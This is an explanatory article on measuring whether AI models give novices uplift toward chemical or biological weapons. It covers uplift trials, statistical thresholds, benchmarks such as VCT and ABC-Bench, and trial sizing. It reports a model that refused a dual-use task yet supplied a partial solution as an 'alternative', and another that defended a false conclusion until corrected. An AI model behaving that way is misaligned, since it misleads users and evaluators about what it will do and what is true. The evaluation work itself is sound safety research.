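The researchers tried the method on an unreleased model with 527 participants, who wrote plans that nobody carried out. One group had only the internet, and another had the model from the start. A third group wrote a plan with the internet on the first day and revised it with the model on the second. The design measures generative uplift, the benefit of having the model while writing a plan from scratch, and revisionist uplift, the benefit of using it to improve an existing plan. Specialists scored the plans without knowing which had involved the model.

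To count as material uplift, an improvement must meet two conditions on the same measure. First, it must be statistically significant at the 5% level, meaning that a difference this large would appear less than 5% of the time if the model had no effect. The researchers used Wilcoxon tests, which compare the ranking of scores and don't assume that they follow a bell curve. They also applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so with 20 comparisons each one would have to be significant at the 0.25% level. Second, the improvement must be at least 10% of the measure's range, for example 10 percentage points on a scale of likelihood. Both conditions have to hold for generative and for revisionist uplift.

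| Domain | Material uplift | Rated expert-level or better | Above the reliability figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | On one of two measures |
| Biological | No | 19% | No |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | No |

Only the radiological domain met every criterion. Amazon then added targeted training and filters, and the model fell below the limits when retested.

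The results for chemical and radiological weapons show why a threshold should not be based on the quality of instruction. Specialists rated the model's help at expert level about equally often in the two domains, but the model produced material uplift in only one. The criterion for interactive instruction was even less informative, since scores in every domain were between 96% and 98%.

The biological result is reassuring only about this model under these conditions. Specialists judged written plans, so the study could not measure whether the model helps people when an experiment fails. The participants also had less training than some of the people covered by Anthropic's CB-1, which gives an undergraduate science degree as its example of a basic background. The criteria do not set a token budget, so the method would need one as a sixth element before being used to judge longer runs.

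Requiring several tests to agree reduces false alarms but makes it easier to miss a real effect. If the method requires an effect of at least 10% of the range, and a model's true effect on some measure is exactly that size, chance will push the estimate below that cutoff about half the time in a single comparison, and the method requires the effect to pass in two. Using many measures gives more chances to catch a dangerous model, but the Bonferroni correction partly offsets this by making each test stricter.

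### Which mistake costs more

Vaccaro and colleagues think safety researchers should worry more about missing dangers than about raising false alarms. They argue that strict corrections for multiple comparisons, such as Bonferroni, can hide real risks, so researchers should report both corrected and uncorrected results. A study should also be large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters for safety.

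Proponents of uplift as the core measure in safety testing argue that the common alternatives leave out the user. Benchmark scores tend to rise with general ability, whether or not a model has become more useful for causing harm. Experts who rate a model's answers don't try to use them. In red-teaming, testers try to make a model produce harmful output, and they usually stop once it does, without checking whether anyone could act on the output or find the same information with a search engine.

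Their measure, U, is the performance of people with the model divided by the performance of people without it. If 5% of amateurs succeed alone and 15% succeed with the model, U is 3. They give a fivefold increase as an example of a limit.

The ratio is easy to understand and lets researchers compare tasks scored in different units, but it works poorly when the success rate without the model is high or very low. If 25% of people succeed without the model, U cannot exceed 4 even if everyone with the model succeeds, so no model could cross a fivefold limit. If nobody succeeds without the model, a single success with it makes U infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite value as a warning that people have gained a new ability, but in a small trial it could easily be luck. If each group has 30 people and only one person succeeds, there is a 50% chance that this person had the model, even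 if the model is useless. A threshold should therefore state the ratio, the difference in percentage points, and the number of participants.

Their most useful advice is to support a claim that a model is safe with an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out an effect as large as the limit. A result that is "not significant" may only mean that the study was too small. Suppose the bell trial has 100 people in each group, and 5 succeed without the model and 15 with it. The difference is 10 points, below the limit of 15, but the 90% confidence interval, the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well, runs from about 3 to 17. Because that range includes 15, the trial has not shown that the model is under the limit. With 400 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would run from about 7 to 13, and the trial would support the claim.

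Gupta and colleagues' rule suits a company that needs good evidence before it declares that a threshold has been crossed, while an equivalence test suits one that wants to declare that it hasn't. A framework should state which claim needs proof, because a small study often can't support either.

### Warning levels below the threshold

To show that a model crosses a threshold covering a whole weapons project, an evaluator needs evidence about every stage from design to release, and nobody could ethically run that test. But one missing or doubtful stage is enough to conclude that the model falls short. Decisions therefore lean towards "not crossed", even when everyone involved is honest.

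A developer could keep the two main thresholds and add warning levels below them, each tied to one bottleneck and to something measurable, such as how long novices take to finish a stage or how often a specialist has to correct the model's work. For the bell, the first warning level might be reached when amateurs with the model correctly explain a crack twice as often as amateurs without it. The developer would then run the full eight-week trial. The second might be reached when the success rate rises by 5 points, and the developer would then limit who can use the model.

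Companies have tried versions of this. In 2024 Anthropic turned its threshold for models that can copy themselves and operate alone into a "checkpoint", which triggers more testing but does not automatically require stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels in some domains in April 2026. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes these levels but notes that the company still relies on its own judgement, with little outside accountability.

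A safety margin in Anthropic's first policy worked less well. It was a sixfold buffer, meant to ensure that tests gave warning before a model reached the threshold. Anthropic (2026) reports that its evaluations in one domain were not designed to establish this buffer, and that its methods could not confidently predict the margin. The company replaced the figure with informal estimates. A warning level based on something observed in a trial avoids this problem, because nobody has to predict how far away the danger is.

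The main objection is that every extra level adds another arbitrary cutoff. If 15 points is a judgement call, so is 5, and people will argue about both. Anthropic made a related point in 2025, when it dropped a commitment to define tests for the next level in advance. It said that capability thresholds do not naturally fall into discrete levels and that keeping the commitment would add unnecessary complexity.

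The objection is strongest when a lower level triggers expensive restrictions. If it triggers only a larger trial, setting the level slightly too low wastes some money, while having no level may mean nobody runs the trial. Developers already make decisions about models near a threshold. Anthropic judged that its model Claude Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2 and added protections against that threat anyway. A warning level would have committed the company to that response before it saw the results. One or two such levels, each with a specified response, are probably worth the extra argument. With a dozen, some would always be triggered, and staff would learn to ignore them.

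## Testing the model alone

Evaluators test a model's own ability mainly by asking it expert questions and marking the answers, or by giving it software tools and a job to finish, which researchers call an agent task. Question sets test whether the model can solve a problem that someone else has already described, while agent tasks test whether it can carry out a procedure, notice its mistakes and produce something that works. Both are cheap enough to repeat with every new model, but they don't measure uplift because no novice takes part.

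### The Virology Capabilities Test

The main question set in biology is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which has 322 questions about practical laboratory problems. Each describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next.

According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists averaging nearly six years of research experience wrote more than 500 questions for the test, based on their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited the questions in a double-blind process. Non-experts then tried to answer them with a search engine, and SecureBio dropped those they could answer. SecureBio also left out a small amount of virology that it considered too hazardous, so the test measures skill at ordinary methods that a weapons project might also need.

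To set the human baseline, SecureBio gave each expert virologist questions from the specialities they had named. The experts scored 22.1% on average, which looks very low for people working in their own fields.

Part of the reason is the format, which requires the test-taker to select every correct statement from a list and no incorrect ones. Suppose a question has six statements, and an expert judges each one correctly 80% of the time. If the judgements are independent, the expert's chance of getting all six right is 0.8^6, or 26%. A model that judges each statement correctly 90% of the time would score 53%. A model can therefore double an expert's score while being only modestly better on each statement.

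The answer key also favours models. Each answer is the consensus of a few virologists, and individual experts were worse at identifying that consensus than SecureBio had expected. SecureBio suggests that models do well because they have learned from the writing of many specialists. In a few cases, models consistently disagreed with the key. If the key is wrong in any of these cases, a model that answered every question correctly would score below 100%.

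The first model to beat the median expert was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, before reasoning models were available. Scores have risen since:

| Test-taker | Date | VCT score |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, in their own specialities | 2025 | 22.1% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 35% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 48% |
| GPT-5.5, before release | April 2026 | 52.0% |
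| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | About 54% |

The figures for o1 and Claude Opus 4.5 come from TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a public tracker. The two GPT-5 results come from SecureBio's own tests, and the later one appears in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. Since the testers may have used different settings, gaps of two or three points mean little. According to SecureBio, GPT-5.5 outscored every expert who had taken the test, which only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done before.

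### LAB-Bench and WMDP

In June 2025, Ho and Berg found that the three public benchmarks developers most often reported for biological risk were VCT, LAB-Bench and WMDP. LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, uses multiple-choice questions to test whether a model would make a useful research assistant. Its tasks include reading figures, working with genetic sequences and finding errors in protocols. It covers general biology and was not designed to measure dangerous skills. OpenAI wrote a harder, open-ended version of the protocol section. A successor to the whole benchmark, *LABBench2*, appeared in April 2026.

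WMDP has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology and 408 on chemistry. Its creators designed it partly to help researchers make models "unlearn" hazardous knowledge, and it is still suited to checking whether unlearning has worked. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* reports that o1 scored about 87%, compared with 60% for human experts, but notes that the questions focus on theory.

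### ABC-Bench and agent tasks

Answering a question about a procedure is easier than carrying it out. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on three tasks that combine biology with programming. The models had to design DNA fragments that join to form a given sequence, deal with the screening that suppliers apply to DNA orders, and write a program for a laboratory robot to carry out a standard DNA-joining reaction.

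Each model attempted each task ten times. A program scored the results against fixed criteria, such as whether the code ran and whether the robot would move the right volumes. This makes scoring quick and repeatable, and avoids disagreements between human markers.

For comparison, the researchers hired biologists with a PhD or equivalent industry experience and at least two years of programming in Python. They had up to five hours per task and were not allowed to use AI. In total, they spent 175 hours on the tasks. The table gives average scores out of 1 for the experts and a selection of the models, leaving out the attempts that a model refused:

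| Test-taker | Fragment design | Order screening | Robot program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.96 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 (refused 58%) | Refused all | 0.90 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.91 (refused 28%) | Refused all | 0.73 (refused 10%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.94 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.73 |

Every model beat the median expert on the tasks it did not refuse. Models did worst on the screening task, which has no published method to follow. Kimi K2.5, whose weights anyone can download, refused almost nothing.

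The researchers also checked whether the robot programs worked in a real laboratory. They used OpenAI's o4-mini-high, an older model, with harmless DNA from a commercial kit. A human assistant gave it the kit's instructions and photographs of the robot, told it where the materials were, and passed on any error messages. The model calculated the volumes and wrote the program. Sequencing confirmed that all three experiments produced the intended DNA.

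The laboratory runs went better than the simulated ones. In the simulations, the model could check its program with software but didn't always do so thoroughly. In the laboratory, a human assistant kept sending it error messages until the program ran. A model's score can therefore depend on whether the test makes it check its work. The three laboratory successes are good evidence that the programs can work, but because they relied on a standard kit and a human assistant, they are weak evidence that the model could run a laboratory.

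*Measuring Biological Capabilities and Risks of AI Agents*, a guide to interpreting such tests, warns that their meaning depends on choices about how to define, design, run, score and document them. Test developers often don't state these choices.

ABC-Bench's tasks can largely be completed by writing code, so they don't test skills such as persuading a supplier or handling samples. The human experts worked from an earlier version of the instructions, which gave more hints about the biology. The models ran at the highest reasoning setting or token limit their providers supported, so a low score is less likely to be due to a small budget than at a default setting.

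ABC-Bench gives partial credit, so a score of 0.73 on the robot task doesn't mean that 73% of the programs would work. A model could get a similar average by writing programs that each meet most of the criteria but fail the rest, and a single error, such as adding the wrong volume, may ruin the whole reaction. Evaluators who need to know how often a model completes the task should report both the average score and the share of attempts that meet every criterion.

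The researchers published the instructions for two of the tasks and withheld the screening instructions for safety reasons. Withholding them was sensible, but it prevents outsiders from fully checking the hardest task.

### What a failed test can rule out

Developers have mostly used these as rule-out tests, meaning that failure is evidence that a model is safe, but a pass doesn't show that it is dangerous. A model that could guide a novice through a weapons project should also be able to solve ordinary laboratory problems, so one that can't solve them probably isn't capable enough to be dangerous. But a model that can solve them may still be unable to help a novice with the rest of the project.

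Return to the bronze bell. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model would cross the threshold for helping amateurs cast one. Before running an eight-week trial, she gives the model a written test on faults in castings. She expects 95% of models above the threshold to pass. The value of the result depends on how many models below the threshold would also pass:

| Models below the threshold that pass | Chance of being above it after a failure | Chance of being above it after a pass |
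|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 70% |
| 90% | 11% | 21% |

In the first row, a failure is very reassuring and a pass justifies running the trial. In the second, a pass raises the estimate only from 20% to 21%. That test is saturated, meaning models score so highly that it no longer distinguishes between them.

Failing the test can also become weaker evidence that a model is below the threshold. If the test is still hard but poor elicitation lets only 60% of models above the threshold pass, the chance that a failing model is above the threshold rises from 1% to 10%. A rule-out test therefore depends on the evaluator seriously trying to get the model to pass.

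People call a test "saturated" when it can no longer rank models or when it can no longer rule out danger. Anthropic called VCT saturated in its report on the Claude 4 models because a model had beaten the experts. Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake, since the best score at the time was only 43.8%. They were right in the first sense, because VCT could still rank models. But a test can no longer rule out danger once models pass the level that evaluators treated as reassuring, even if their scores are far from perfect.

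In Ho and Berg's review, benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's, and most of the public ones were close to saturation. The companies often described their other tests too briefly for outsiders to interpret. For example, Anthropic set a fivefold uplift limit without explaining the scale, although people with only the internet already scored 25%, and five times that is more than 100%.

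Ho and Berg concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. They still thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because the tests could no longer rule out the danger. This is the right way to treat a saturated rule-out test, because saturation removes the company's evidence of safety but doesn't prove that the model is dangerous.

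Developers have since changed some of their practices. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in the family, including the cheapest, as High in biological and chemical risk. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have used tasks from ABC-Bench. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI let SecureBio test it with the company's biological filters switched off and supplied a version that had not been trained to refuse. OpenAI advised SecureBio on how to get the best performance, but SecureBio chose its own methods. xAI, one of the four companies for which Ho and Berg found no published biological tests, now says it tests biological ability before release and uses an outside evaluator, LatchBio.

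Comparisons between companies have also become easier. Ho and Berg had complained that one company's models were rarely run on another's tests. SecureBio publishes a dashboard of scores for models from nine companies, all tested through a standard process. The dashboard should also show when a test saturates.

Harder tests are only a temporary solution, because models will eventually pass them too. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares a new model, Beam, with 12 others on SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers practical work with pathogens of higher concern. All 13 models scored between 48.3% and 61%, above the report's expert reference score of 31%, and only one point separated the top five.

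Evaluators can get more from an old test by looking at individual questions. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, did this for RAND with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It estimates the ability of each test-taker together with the difficulty of each question and how well the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. In a common version, the chance of a correct answer is

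p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply it separates people. The information a question gives about ability is a²p(1 − p), which is highest when p is 50%. A question that a model has a 98% chance of answering correctly gives about one-thirteenth as much information.

Ellison and colleagues found that many biology tasks were no longer informative, but that a set of harder ones still separated the models. Recent progress was concentrated in difficult tasks thought to be relevant to real risks. Averaging scores over the whole benchmark would partly hide this progress, because the easy questions have no room for improvement. The method can also save money. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* applied it to eight safety benchmarks and reports predicting models' performance from only 1–3% of the questions.

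### How scores mislead

Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm. If they are right, evaluators should look first for errors that make a model seem weaker than it is.

Refusals are the most common source of such errors. The evaluator can count them as wrong answers, leave them out or test a version of the model that doesn't refuse. On the fragment design task in ABC-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 refused 58% of attempts and scored 1.00 on the rest. Counting the refusals as zero would reduce its score to 0.42. The lower score is closer to what an ordinary user would get, while 1.00 is a better guide to what someone could get after stealing the weights and removing the refusals.

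Published tests score refusals differently. Liu and colleagues left them out, while *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* counted them as zero in its long-form virology test. Leaving refusals out can also mislead, because the questions a model answers may be easier than those it refuses. SecureBio reports that Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test and outscored GPT-5.5 on the rest, which is too small a share to support a comparison. Testing a version of the model that doesn't refuse measures ability more clearly.

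In the same tests, GPT-5.5 sometimes said it couldn't help with a dual-use task and then gave a partly correct solution as an "alternative". Evaluators should therefore grade any text that follows a refusal before scoring the response as zero.

Leaked questions usually make a model look more skilled than it is. If a question and its answer were in the training data, the model can repeat the answer without having the skill. Keeping tests private reduces this risk, and SecureBio has done so with some of its newer ones, according to its *2025 in Review*. An evaluator who suspects a leak can write new questions of the same difficulty. If the model scores 90% on the old set and 65% on the new one, 65% is the better estimate of its skill.

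Multiple-choice tests also reward guessing. If a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest from four options, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/4. WMDP has four options per question, so the experts' 60% would correspond to knowing 47% of the answers, and o1's 87% to knowing 83%. Correcting for guessing widens the gap between them from 27 points to 36. The formula is only a rough guide, because people can often eliminate an option or two.

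The correction for guessing has to account for the number of options. *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks* (2026) used questions with between 2 and 10 options and compared accuracy with the chance level for each question. It also tested whether reordering the options changed a model's answer. Lucky guesses are rare on VCT because someone guessing at random on six true-or-false statements would get all of them right only about 1.6% of the time.

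Open-ended questions avoid the problem but are harder to mark. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried automatically marking laboratory instructions written by a model. They concluded that the marker's accuracy needed more rigorous study before anyone could rely on it.

Human baselines can make a model look more impressive than it is. In ABC-Bench, the experts had to write code for the fragment design task, although a biologist would normally use a dedicated design program or work by hand, and some lost marks through programming errors. The experts also got no feedback between tasks, while the researchers had refined the models' instructions over several versions. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the experts could probably have done better. Baselines can also make a model look less impressive than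 it is, as in FutureHouse's original LAB-Bench comparison, where the humans could use tools and the models could not.

Small groups of experts make percentiles unreliable. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was in the 100th percentile on the robot task, but only nine experts had done it. Even if those nine were a random sample, up to 28% of similar experts could still be better than the model, at 95% confidence. On another SecureBio test, the only expert to beat GPT-5.5 had answered just two questions.

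Experts wrote VCT's questions, and their phrasing includes details that a novice might miss. SecureBio partly accepts this objection, but replies that manuals, tutorials and AI models can help a novice reach the point where expert advice becomes necessary. That is plausible, but VCT doesn't test whether novices can get that far.

Evaluators could ask a model the same question in two ways. For a jammed film camera, an expert might write: "The second shutter curtain catches up with the first at fast speeds. Which spring should I adjust?" A novice might write: "One side of my photos is dark." If the model solves 80% of the problems in the first form and 30% in the second, the lower figure is more relevant to a safety threshold about helping novices. The test should also let the model ask follow-up questions, because a good adviser would ask which speeds cause the problem.

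A novice may also be unable to recognise a wrong answer. Three biologists at SecureBio spent about 22 hours talking with GPT-5.5 and generally found its scientific reasoning strong. But it sometimes misinterpreted a published paper, and when they asked further questions, it defended the false conclusion until they pointed out the error.

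## Testing people who use the model

In an uplift trial, researchers divide people at random into a group that can use the model and a group that can't, then compare how many in each group succeed. If people chose their own group, the more capable ones might all pick the model, and the researchers couldn't separate the effect of the participants' ability from the effect of the model.

### How a trial is built

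A testable threshold, such as the one for the bronze bell, already settles most of the design. The researchers then have to make the comparison fair:

- Training: everyone gets the same lesson in using language models before the draw. If only the model group gets it, the result mixes the effect of the model with the effect of the lesson.
- Primary outcome: the researchers name in advance the one result that will decide the main question. With 20 independent outcomes and a useless model, there is a 64% chance that at least one looks significant at the 5% level.
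- Dropouts: people who give up count as failures in the group they started in. Otherwise a group could look good because its weakest members left.
- Blinded scoring: the inspector looking for flaws doesn't know which group made which bell. The participants do know whether they have the model, and may work harder or give up sooner because of it.
- Registration: the researchers file their plan before they start, so they can't quietly change the outcome to suit the data. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that government AI institutes keep a secure register for plans too sensitive to publish.

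Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend a third condition, in which the model does the task alone. They divide the score of people with the model by the score of people alone or the model alone, whichever is higher. Suppose amateurs score 10% on a written exam, the model scores 60%, and amateurs with the model score 40%. The uplift over amateurs alone is fourfold, but Vaccaro and colleagues' ratio is 40/60, or 0.67, so the amateurs get less out of the model than it achieves alone. This condition only works for tasks the model can do by itself, which excludes physical tasks such as casting a bell.

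A trial about weapons also needs a harmless task to stand in for the dangerous one. Vaccaro and colleagues propose describing tasks by a common set of features and checking that results on one task predict results on similar tasks. They suggest that the prediction should account for more than a quarter of the variation. Researchers can't check in this way whether results on the harmless task predict results on the dangerous one, because they would have to run the dangerous task.

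### Early trials of written plans

The first trials asked people to plan an attack on paper. In 2024 Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND compared plans written with and without language models and found no significant difference in their scores. One model lowered the scores slightly and another raised them slightly. The participants used public versions of the models, whose refusals hindered them.

The same year, OpenAI tested a research version of GPT-4 with weaker safeguards in a trial of 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. The model raised the experts' average accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but OpenAI could not rule out that the gains were due to chance.

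In 2025 Anthropic tested two generations of Claude in planning trials with novices. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. The trial for Claude Opus 4 found more uplift and contributed to the company's decision to strengthen its safeguards. According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, some earlier uplift studies had only 8 to 10 participants.

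A good plan can still fail in the lab, so researchers also began to test people doing physical work. Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025) had ten novices modify harmless bacteria to make a protein. The result was not statistically significant, but a study of ten people is unlikely to produce a significant result unless the effect is very large.

### A trial in a real laboratory

The largest laboratory trial so far is the one Musheno cites, which had 153 participants. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Most of the researchers work at Active Site, a non-profit in Massachusetts. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members develop the models, helped fund the trial, but the funders had no authority over its design.

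The participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields, so they fit the "basic technical background" in several companies' thresholds fairly well. After everyone had four hours of training in using language models, the researchers randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use only the internet, with language models and AI search summaries blocked. The other 77 could also use the current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally filter risky questions and answers.

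Between June and August 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They used harmless materials to work on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff gave them goals but no instructions. They had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could try each task as often as they liked.

Two couriers collected the finished samples and mixed the groups' work together before testing. The scorers and statisticians did not know who had used a model, and the researchers wrote their analysis plan before finding out. After the trial, while still blinded, they lowered the pass mark for one task because participants had received too little material to reach the original mark.

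The primary outcome was completing three core tasks: growing human cells, joining pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%), a gap that two more successes in the model group would have reversed.

The ratio in the table is the success rate with models divided by the rate without them. Some of the percentages are calculated from the ratios and differences that Hong and colleagues published.

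| Task | Internet only | With models | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes accurately | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Growing human cells | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Joining pieces of DNA | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

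None of the differences in the table are statistically significant. The closest is for growing cells, which the model group also achieved about six days earlier. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% succeeded with models and 63% without. That difference is significant on its own, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because the researchers tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of comparisons.

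Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. More people in the model group completed 21 of the 22. This suggests that models help people get started and go further, but the 21 results aren't independent, since anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones.

After seeing the results, the researchers combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which starts from a broad range of possible effects and narrows it using the data. They estimated that access to language models multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. This is the best single estimate from the trial, but it is exploratory. For completing all three core tasks, the same method gives 1.32 (interval 0.69 to 2.35).

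The models did worst at helping people join DNA, often giving wrong sequences and recommending the wrong materials. People with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but were no quicker to request the right ones. Joe Torres, who helped lead the trial, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because video is better at showing technique.

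Rodriguez, Mak and Admans analysed the participants' conversations for SecureBio and RAND in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026). They also found frequent wrong advice, and concluded that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. This matters for forecasting because developers can correct a model's errors more easily than they can give a novice hands-on skill.

Participants in the trial didn't have to set up a laboratory, acquire materials or combine the tasks into one process, as they would in a real project, so 5.2% is not an estimate of the chance that a novice could make a weapon.

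### How many people a trial needs

Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core tasks. They needed about 75 people per group for a 90% chance of detecting that difference. Specialists and experienced forecasters in a companion survey predicted lower rates, 12% and 27%, but these were still far too high.

The chance of detecting an effect that really exists is called statistical power. When a trial compares two success rates, it needs approximately this many people in each group:

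n = [z₁√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates and p̄ is their average. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, which can detect an effect in either direction, z₁ is 1.96. For 80% power, z₂ is 0.84.

Suppose 6% of people succeed without the model and 12% with it. The expression in square brackets is 1.96 × 0.405 + 0.84 × 0.402, or about 1.13, and its square is 1.28. Dividing by 0.06², or 0.0036, gives 356 people per group, or 712 in total, nearly five times as many as Hong and colleagues had. If everyone attended all 39 sessions, they would spend about 111,000 hours in the laboratory between them.

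The number needed depends heavily on the size of the effect:

| Effect of the model | Success rates | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 6% and 8.4% | About 1,820 |
| 2 times | 6% and 12% | 356 |
| 3 times | 6% and 18% | 114 |
| 5 times | 6% and 30% | About 40 |

Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They used a one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement and needs fewer people than a two-sided test. With a one-sided test, an 80% chance of detecting a doubling would take 281 people per group. The 95% chance that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend would take 589 people per group with a two-sided test.

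A trial this small can still rule out a very large effect. The interval for the primary outcome, 0.24 to 2.62, excludes a fivefold increase but not a doubling. For the difference in success rates, the interval runs from a fall of 9.9 percentage points to a rise of 6.9. A company that set its limit at a rise of 15 points could therefore cite the trial as evidence that these models fell below it for these users.

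An easier task would make trials cheaper. Detecting a rise in the success rate from 30% to 60% takes only about 42 people per group, even though this is also a doubling. But an easier task may leave out the stage where novices usually fail. Researchers can keep the hard task and also record how far each person gets, as long as they decide in advance which steps to measure.

### Novices at a computer

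The other large trial published in February 2026 found a much stronger effect on tasks done *in silico*, meaning on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by researchers mainly from the American firm Scale AI and SecureBio, used eight sets of tasks, including the Virology Capabilities Test, LAB-Bench, Humanity's Last Exam and ABC-Bench. The most involved exercise allowed up to 13 hours.

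Ten people, mostly with degrees in subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered the multiple-choice and short written questions over two months. They alternated between working with models and with only the internet. Another 47 people, with scientific or technical backgrounds and Python experience, each did the programming tasks under one of these two conditions. People using models could compare answers from several, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

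In the paper, novices' adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17% with models, a factor of roughly 3.5. The paper reports that they were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so the ratio overstates the change in accuracy.

Novices with models did better on seven of the eight sets. Their score rose from 5.1% to 27.7% on the Virology Capabilities Test and from 10.4% to 41.3% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. On the DNA fragment task in ABC-Bench, it rose from 0.17 to 0.78 out of 1.

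The exception was the long virology exercise, where people with only the internet scored 0.58 and those with models scored 0.53. The researchers had given every participant the scientific paper describing the method, so the models probably helped less. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, which makes this result hard to interpret.

Novices using models beat experts on three of the four task sets that had expert scores. The comparison favours the novices, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI, while novices had up to an hour and a half on the virology questions.

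The small number of people is a bigger weakness. Only ten novices answered all the non-programming questions, and another ten might have done noticeably better or worse, however many questions each person answered. Some participants in the trial also had experience testing language models.

The paper also notes that 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty with the safeguards. The researchers got this figure mainly from free-text comments, in which a participant might not mention a refusal. It is still a poor result for the safeguards, since the questions were relevant to biological weapons.

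### When the model does better alone

The paper compares assisted novices with models working alone, as Vaccaro and colleagues recommend. The last column shows the assisted novices' score divided by the model's score. The model's score is that of the best model on Humanity's Last Exam and the average across models on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test.

| Test | Novices with models | Models alone | Ratio |
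|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% | 0.51 |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 60.5% | 0.70 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% | 1.00 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 21.1% | 1.32 |

On the molecular biology test, novices using the model scored roughly half what the model scored alone. Many participants tried to check the models' answers, but a novice who checks a correct answer may end up rejecting it. People who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Assisted novices also judged their own accuracy poorly, averaging about 45% when they said they were completely certain.

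The result on Humanity's Last Exam was the opposite, perhaps because people could search for sources and try several approaches. A few participants also found exam questions posted online, so the advantage may not be entirely due to teamwork.

The gap between a model's own score and its users' score has probably grown since the trial. Hindustan Times reports that the latest models alone score 55% to 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 28% for assisted novices. The novices used older models, so these figures don't measure how much the score drops when a person uses the model. But they show that a new model's own score would be a misleading estimate of its users' score.

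People may also use very little of the compute available to them. In the laboratory trial, the heaviest user used 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks, and some used almost none. McFadyen and colleagues allowed a model at least 5 million tokens for a single attempt, although the two studies may count tokens differently. A higher limit would not have helped someone who asked few questions much, unless the model used the extra tokens to work longer on each answer.

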